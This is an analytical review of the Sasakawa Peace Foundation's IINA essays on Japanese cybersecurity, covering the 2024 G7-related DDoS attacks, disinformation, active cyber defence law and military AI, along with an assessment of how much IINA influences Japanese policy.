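### Denial-of-service attacks around the 2024 G7 summit

The policy papers propose institutions but rarely test them against a case. IINA's articles on cyberattacks start from recorded events but have much less evidence on who ordered the attacks or what harm they did. The articles' main author is Jun Osawa, an SPF senior fellow who served in Japan's National Security Secretariat from 2014 to 2016. SPF's profile, *Jun Osawa*, also lists him as head of a cyber research office at a government-backed IT agency.

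In *Cyberattacks and Disinformation Linked to Diplomatic Events* (October 2024), Osawa described attacks around the G7 summit in Italy that June. The G7 had agreed to use frozen Russian assets to raise about $50 billion for Ukraine. Over the same days, as Switzerland prepared to host a peace conference on Ukraine, attackers hit Swiss government websites and several Japanese ones. They used distributed denial of service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a system with so many requests that real users cannot get through.

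The Japanese attacks targeted name servers, the machines that turn a web address into the numeric address of the right computer. The attackers requested huge numbers of made-up addresses under a real domain. Since no other server had stored answers for these addresses, every request went to the organisation's own name server. Once that server failed, users could not find the real websites, even if the sites were still running.

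The worst outage was at the Government Public Key Infrastructure, which verifies the state's digital signatures. It was down from 16:17 on 14 June until 05:08 the next morning. A professor at Chukyo University who monitors such attacks saw an attack on the same domain from 16:17 until 05:10. Japan's Digital Agency never gave a cause, but the times match to within two minutes, so Osawa's conclusion that the attack caused the outage is convincing.

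Osawa's conclusion about the motive is weaker. He thinks the attack was retaliation for Japan's support for Ukraine, and his evidence is that it happened during the summit. But he doesn't say how often attackers hit Japanese government sites. If they did so in one week out of three, an attack during a summit would be little evidence of retaliation.

He also infers from the timing that a group close to the Kremlin attacked Japan before the 2023 summit in Hiroshima, but those attacks ran for about two months. At the time, a Japanese official called it only "a possibility" that attackers had chosen Japan because it was the host, according to the South China Morning Post's *Cyberattacks increased in Japan ahead of G7 meeting about AI risks*.

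Outside evidence makes Osawa's reading more plausible. Alvarez (2025) studied NoName057, the pro-Russian group Osawa blames for one wave of the Swiss attacks, and found that its operations across 29 countries consistently coincided with political events, sanctions and announcements of military aid. This does not connect the group to the Japanese outage, and Osawa cites no claim of responsibility for it.

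He does cite a group's claim of responsibility for attacks on Japanese sites on 19 February 2024, the day of a conference in Tokyo on rebuilding Ukraine. But he dates the group's statement to 13 February, six days before the attacks, so either one of the dates is wrong or the statement was about something else.

Osawa calls the June outage serious because it stopped procedures that need the government's digital authentication, though he does not say how many. The outage began late on a Friday afternoon and ended early on Saturday morning, so most of it fell outside office hours.

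The article also covers two false stories about the Tokyo conference. One used a composite photograph to claim that an American official had pressed Prime Minister Kishida for money, and it drew 700,000 views on X. Osawa leaves open who spread it. He does not mention AI, and his only advice is to "remain vigilant".

### Attacks through network edge devices

In May 2024 Osawa wrote about attacks on devices at the edge of an organisation's network in *ネットワーク境界機器を狙う中国のサイバー攻撃と米国の能動的サイバー防御(ACD)*, whose title names China as the attacker. During the pandemic many organisations set up virtual private networks (VPNs) so that staff could work from home. VPN equipment connects the internal network to the internet, so an attacker who takes control of it can get past the defences that protect the rest of the organisation's systems. Attackers can do this by exploiting a weakness in the equipment, without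 using AI. Osawa reports that such attacks have increased since about 2023.

Governments support the attribution to China. IC3's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (August 2025), a joint advisory, describes Chinese state-sponsored groups that break into routers at the edge of networks and alter them to keep long-term access. It covers espionage worldwide, so it supports the general pattern more than any particular Japanese case.

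SPF's cyber security website, *Enhancing National Cyber Security*, carries only the opening paragraphs of this piece, in Japanese, and links to IINA for the rest. Osawa's English author page lists five IINA pieces, but not this one.

### Disinformation in the Indo-Pacific

SPF's *インド太平洋地域のディスインフォメーション情勢分析* (2023) reprints the ten articles of its Japanese disinformation series, which began in May 2022, along with talks by guest speakers. Most of the articles compare laws and countermeasures, but two look closely at elections.

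Tomoko Nagasako's article on Australia shows how hard attribution is. Before the 2019 election, hackers broke into the networks of parliament and the main parties, and Australian intelligence blamed China. During the campaign, a false story spread that the Labor Party planned a 40% "death tax". Facebook found no evidence of foreign influence behind it, and Nagasako thinks Chinese involvement unlikely. The official task force found no foreign interference in the election.

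She nevertheless concludes that China very probably tried to influence it through disinformation, though she admits the evidence is less clear than in other countries. The break-in is good evidence of spying but weak evidence of a disinformation campaign. Her recommendation does not depend on that conclusion. She wants Japan to learn from Australia's task force, which brings together the election commission, police, intelligence agencies and several ministries.

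The most careful treatment of effects in the series is by Masato Kajimoto of the University of Hong Kong, who asks whether fact-checking works. In the Philippines in 2019, 11 news organisations and three universities checked 131 claims, but the two opposition candidates targeted by false stories still lost. In Okinawa in 2018, the candidate targeted by most of the false stories won. Kajimoto draws no conclusion about fact-checking from either result, since nobody knows how the votes would have gone without the false stories or the corrections.

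Satoshi Narihara, a law professor at Kyushu University, discusses deepfakes (false video or images made with AI) in his article on the United States. He describes a 2020 federal law that funds research on detecting them and laws in California and Texas that restrict them in election campaigns. He suggests that Japan consider similarly narrow rules, because a democracy that regulates speech too broadly starts to resemble the governments it is defending itself against.

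In his article on Singapore, Kei Koga describes a law that lets ministers decide what counts as false. They used it 39 times between November 2019 and September 2022, and about half the cases concerned COVID-19. Koga finds the government cautious so far, but he doubts that other democracies could adopt a law with so few checks on ministers.

Some of the articles are now more dated than others. In January 2024, Nagasako told a seminar at the Nakasone Peace Institute that disinformation in the Philippines had been mainly domestic until about 2022, but that influence operations by Chinese state media had grown since 2023.

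### Active cyber defence

Osawa's June 2025 article, *Achieving Cross-Domain Security in New Frontiers through Active Cyber Defense*, is about a law on active cyber defence, which means detecting and disrupting attacks at their source before they do damage. Osawa had argued for the idea as an expert witness in parliament that March. The article describes the bill as awaiting a vote in the upper house, although parliament had passed it on 16 May, five weeks before the English version appeared. The government plans to have the full system working by 2027, according to a Kyodo report carried by the science agency JST.

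Under the law, operators of critical infrastructure must report attacks. The government may collect internet traffic without consent if it crosses Japan's borders, but not if it stays inside the country. Software must filter out everything unrelated to attacks. Police officers, and in more serious cases the Self-Defense Forces, may enter an attacker's system and disable it. An independent commission must normally approve this first, but in an emergency they may inform it afterwards.

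Osawa sees no convincing reason to think the law violates the constitutional secrecy of communications. He wants the government to follow it with five- and ten-year plans linking cyberspace, space and the electromagnetic spectrum. He mentions AI in one sentence, as a reason such plans are urgent.

He does not consider whether the new powers would work against the attacks he had described eight months earlier. In an attack with made-up addresses, the requests usually arrive through ordinary servers that also handle genuine traffic, so Japan could not simply disable the machines that appear to be sending them. It would have to find whoever controls the attack, who would probably be abroad.

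That raises a legal question that Osawa does not address. Yamaguchi (2025), of the defence ministry's research institute, notes that some states would regard entry into computers on their territory as a violation of sovereignty. Japan might justify such entry as a countermeasure or on grounds of necessity. But international law allows countermeasures only against a state that is responsible for a wrongful act, and the timing of an attack is weak evidence of responsibility. Japan could plead necessity even if no state were responsible, but only in response to a grave and imminent danger, and a Friday-night outage might not meet that standard.

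Sasaki (2025), at the same institute, warns that it is hard to judge whether such operations worked because governments conduct them in secret. Harada (2025), another of its researchers, calls active cyber defence a realistic response to a growing threat but not a complete solution. Osawa's plans would be more useful if they set out what the government should measure, such as how long attackers stay offline after an operation and how often operations disable the wrong machine.

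## What can be shown about IINA's role in Japanese security debate

IINA's main writers on technology have worked in government, and their careers are easy to trace. It is much harder to show that officials read the site, and there is no good evidence yet that an IINA essay has changed Japanese policy.

### Authors who have worked in government

In 2014, Nagashima and Osawa both joined the National Security Secretariat, which coordinates security policy for the prime minister. Nagashima's last military post was commandant of the air force's staff college. He later returned to government service as ambassador to Burkina Faso, according to the Nakasone Peace Institute's *NAGASHIMA Jun*. His biography in Loorents and Nagashima (2024), *Bridging Two Oceans*, a paper for an Estonian think tank, dates the appointment to late 2023. That fits a foreign ministry personnel notice that the previous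 ambassador resigned on 14 November that year.

If Nagashima still held the post in April 2025, he wrote IINA's main essay on military AI while serving as an ambassador. An embassy in West Africa has little to do with military AI, but a serving ambassador is less free than a retired general to criticise his government.

Ishii, who wrote the quantum paper, is also a former ambassador. One of the 2025 policy papers is by NATO's head of policy planning. Nagasako was an SPF research fellow when she opened the disinformation series, and by the 2023 fiscal year she was a researcher at the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. Watanabe, the editor, has spent his career in think tanks. The Hudson Institute's *Tsuneo Watanabe* lists ten years at CSIS in Washington, then posts at a Mitsui research institute and the Tokyo Foundation before he joined SPF in 2016.

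Former officials are likely to know which proposals a ministry could carry out, but their careers make their influence harder to detect. If a former official recommends something that the government later does, he may have persuaded it or may have heard about the plan from old colleagues.

### Who reads it

SPF intends IINA for policymakers and other experts, but its page about the site gives no figures for visitors or subscribers. Even a count of visitors would not show how many were officials.

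The clearest trace of IINA in government files is in a grant report from the Nakasone Peace Institute, which has studied information warfare with a three-year foreign ministry grant. The report, for the 2023 fiscal year, lists an essay on conspiracy theories as a threat in cognitive warfare, which Nagasako, a member of the institute's study group, published on IINA that July.

The ministry received a document with a link to the essay on IINA. But the institute wrote that document to account for its grant, and the link does not show that any official read or used the essay. The ministry also asks on its form how the work helped to shape international opinion. The institute answered that its meetings had started too late for it to find out.

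Web searches found no other citations of IINA in Diet records, at the National Diet Library or in the work of foreign think tanks. This is weak evidence that none exist, because web searches miss much of what is in parliamentary, newspaper and journal databases. Searching the Diet's own database for IINA and its regular authors would be a much better test.

None of the 27 notes in Nagashima's paper with Loorents cites IINA, even though the paper is about NATO and Japan, a subject he has often covered for the site. For Japanese sources, the paper relies on government documents and the newspaper Nikkei Asia. One paper proves little, however, and some authors avoid citing themselves.

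Other institutes know more about their audiences but not much more about their effect. The Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA) had 289 online viewers for a webinar on the European elections in June 2024. More than 1,200 people attended or watched its conference in January 2025, where Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba spoke. Foreign ministry officials also sit in on its study groups, some of them online from embassies abroad. But JIIA said in its grant report for the 2024 fiscal year that it had no system for getting clear feedback from these officials, apart from messages through personal contacts. SPF is unlikely to know what officials think of IINA's essays if JIIA struggles to learn what they think of meetings they attend.

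### Proposals and later policy

In August 2023 IINA published a proposal for a NATO centre of excellence, a body that pools expertise alongside the alliance. Japan had already joined the cyber defence centre in Tallinn in 2022, so the proposal cannot have prompted that step. In July 2024, Loorents and Nagashima recommended that Japan work with more of the existing centres, but they did not recommend a new one. They also recommended that NATO open a liaison office in Tokyo and set up a research hub for the region. At that point the allies had not managed to open even the liaison office, because they disagreed about what kind of dialogue they wanted with their Indo-Pacific partners.

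The defence ministry had probably begun work on its guidelines on responsible AI before Nagashima's essay on military AI appeared in April 2025. The guidelines followed two months after the essay, which is very little time for a ministry to draft and approve them, so the timing is weak evidence that the essay influenced them.

The ideas were also already in circulation. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 stressed both responsible use and interoperability, as Iwata notes. In November 2024 JIIA called for Japan to share and jointly develop drone technology with its allies. If Tokyo and Washington now agreed to build military AI together, their officials could have taken the idea from NATO, JIIA, Nagashima or their own staff.

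An IINA author's views match later law most closely on active cyber defence. But the government had already announced the policy in its National Defense Strategy of December 2022, so Osawa's 2025 article cannot have been its source.

Osawa may still have helped the law pass. Besides testifying in parliament, he gave an interview in August 2023 that the Yomiuri newspaper ran under a headline calling cyber defence legislation essential. He also chairs the Nakasone Peace Institute's study group on information warfare. The institute says in its grant report that it held talks and workshops at the foreign ministry, the Cabinet Secretariat, the defence ministry and the Self-Defense Forces, and exchanged views with the foreign ministry three times. If Osawa changed any official's mind, he probably did so in meetings like these.

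Better evidence would be a ministry paper that cites an IINA essay, or an official who remembers using one. An unusual proposal would also be easier to trace than a common one, such as making allied AI systems work together. Few people are likely to have suggested, as Ishii did, that NATO act as secretariat for a new export control regime. If the Japanese government put forward that plan, his paper would be an obvious place to look for its origin.

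### Other Japanese institutes

Iwata, who writes for the National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), the defence ministry's research institute, is more concrete than Nagashima about how military AI can go wrong. In her example, software that tracks civilians through road traffic and mobile phones would miss people who have neither a car nor a phone, and might label someone fetching supplies or caring for a relative as suspicious. Iwata wants commanders' displays to show where data is missing, and commanders to be able to explain why they accepted an AI recommendation as well as why they rejected one. But all twelve of her notes cite American government or NATO documents, and she has no test results either. NIDS states that her views are not its own, so foreign readers should not take them as ministry policy.

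JIIA's two-page chapter on AI and drones, by its research fellow Yuichi Yoshida, contains a proposal that a ministry could act on directly. Yoshida points out that Japan's radio law limits the performance of drones and the power of anti-drone weapons, and wants the government to fix this quickly. Nagashima's essay on military AI contains nothing as specific about Japanese law.

JIIA also has a standing study group on advanced technology and security, part of a three-year project on economic security that the foreign ministry supports with a grant. Institutes that receive such grants must report what they achieved and where they fell short. The reports are sometimes candid, as when JIIA complained about feedback, but much of their content is a count of activities. The Nakasone Peace Institute, for instance, reported 13 interviews and press announcements in a year. SPF pays for IINA from its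 own funds and does not have to submit such a report to a ministry. This protects the site's independence but gives outsiders less information for judging its work.

On the economics of technology, the Institute of Geoeconomics' work is more useful than IINA's essays on military AI. In the institute's *Semiconductor chokepoints define U.S.-China rivalry* (May 2026), Eiki Tagami, who has spent more than 30 years at a Japanese trading house, explains that factories in Kumamoto and Hiroshima still have to send their wafers abroad for the last stages of production. He adds that the chipmaker Rapidus may struggle to recover its costs because it plans to make many kinds of chip in small numbers. The Japan Times also published the article, so it could reach readers who don't visit think tank websites.

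The newest competitor is the Research Institute for Advanced Innovation and GeoStrategy (RAIS), which held its first symposium, on AI and warfare, in Tokyo on 14 May 2026. Defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi gave opening remarks. His participation is better evidence of access to policymakers than anything known about IINA's readers, although it doesn't show that the symposium influenced policy.

The discussion went further than Nagashima on human control. Participants argued that keeping a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person understands how the system can fail. They also wanted Japan to produce cheap weapons in large numbers. The meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids identifying speakers, so readers cannot tell whether a given argument came from a scholar, an officer or someone from a company that hopes to sell the weapons.

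RAIS has specialists in AI and data science and plans to analyse satellite images and social media, so it could produce the original data that IINA's essays on military AI lack. But it also wants to energise Japan's defence industry and is setting up research groups with companies, and its introductory page does not identify who pays for its work. IINA mostly avoids this conflict of interest because SPF has an endowment.

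The institutes differ in format as well as money:

| Outlet | Parent body or funding | Example on technology | Length or notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IINA | SPF, mainly investment income | Nagashima on military AI | 28 notes |
| NIDS | Defence ministry | Iwata on military AI | 9 pages, 12 notes |
| JIIA | Partly foreign ministry grants | Yoshida on AI and drones | 2 pages, no notes |
| Institute of Geoeconomics | International House of Japan | Tagami on semiconductors | Short article, no notes |
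| RAIS | International House of Japan | Symposium on AI and warfare | Summary without named speakers |

By this rough measure Nagashima's essay is the best documented of the five, though the notes say nothing about how good the argument is.

### What the English edition adds

Foreign readers have several other sources of Japanese security analysis in English. JIIA publishes its annual outlook and a series of commentaries, and the Nakasone Peace Institute translates summaries of its meetings on disinformation. IINA's main advantage is its range. Its project outline covers Africa, Central Asia and the Pacific islands as well as the great powers, so readers can find a Japanese view of places that specialist technology institutes rarely discuss.

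IINA's most useful English pieces on technology are about events in Japan. Osawa's account of the 2024 attacks on Japanese name servers has details that a foreign analyst would struggle to find elsewhere in English. Nagashima's essay on military AI adds less, because its sources are mostly Western and a foreign reader could read them directly.

### How wide the range of views is

IINA leans towards the American alliance. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's National Security and Japan-U.S. Program runs the site, and its stated aim, according to the foundation, is to help create peace and a new international order "by cooperating with the United States, friends, and partners". In the 2023 fiscal year the site still belonged to the Security Studies Group. The change may be only a reorganisation, and it does not show that the editors began choosing different articles.

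The authors disagree mostly about how to cooperate, as Ishii and Wilkins do over new institutions. Nagashima comes closer to questioning the alliance itself when he advises Japan to become more independent in space, though he also wants Japanese and American space systems to work together.

A critic could make the more basic objection that if Japanese forces rely on American AI to find targets, Japan might struggle to stay out of an American war over Taiwan, even if its government wanted to. Nagashima's case for joint military AI would be stronger if he answered this. IINA could also publish a reply from someone who rejects his premise, such as a disarmament campaigner or a Japanese engineer who refuses military work.

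Reading work from other Tokyo institutes would only partly correct the lean. JIIA wants Japan's drone plans to allow for cooperation with the United States and Taiwan, and participants at the RAIS symposium treated secure data systems as a problem for the alliance to solve. The institutes also share people. Nagashima advises the Nakasone Peace Institute, Osawa leads its study group, and Nagasako has been a member of that group. JIIA complains that Japan has fewer and fewer young and female researchers, and that those JIIA recruits often also work on other institutes' grant projects. When several of these institutes recommend the same policy, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached their conclusions independently.
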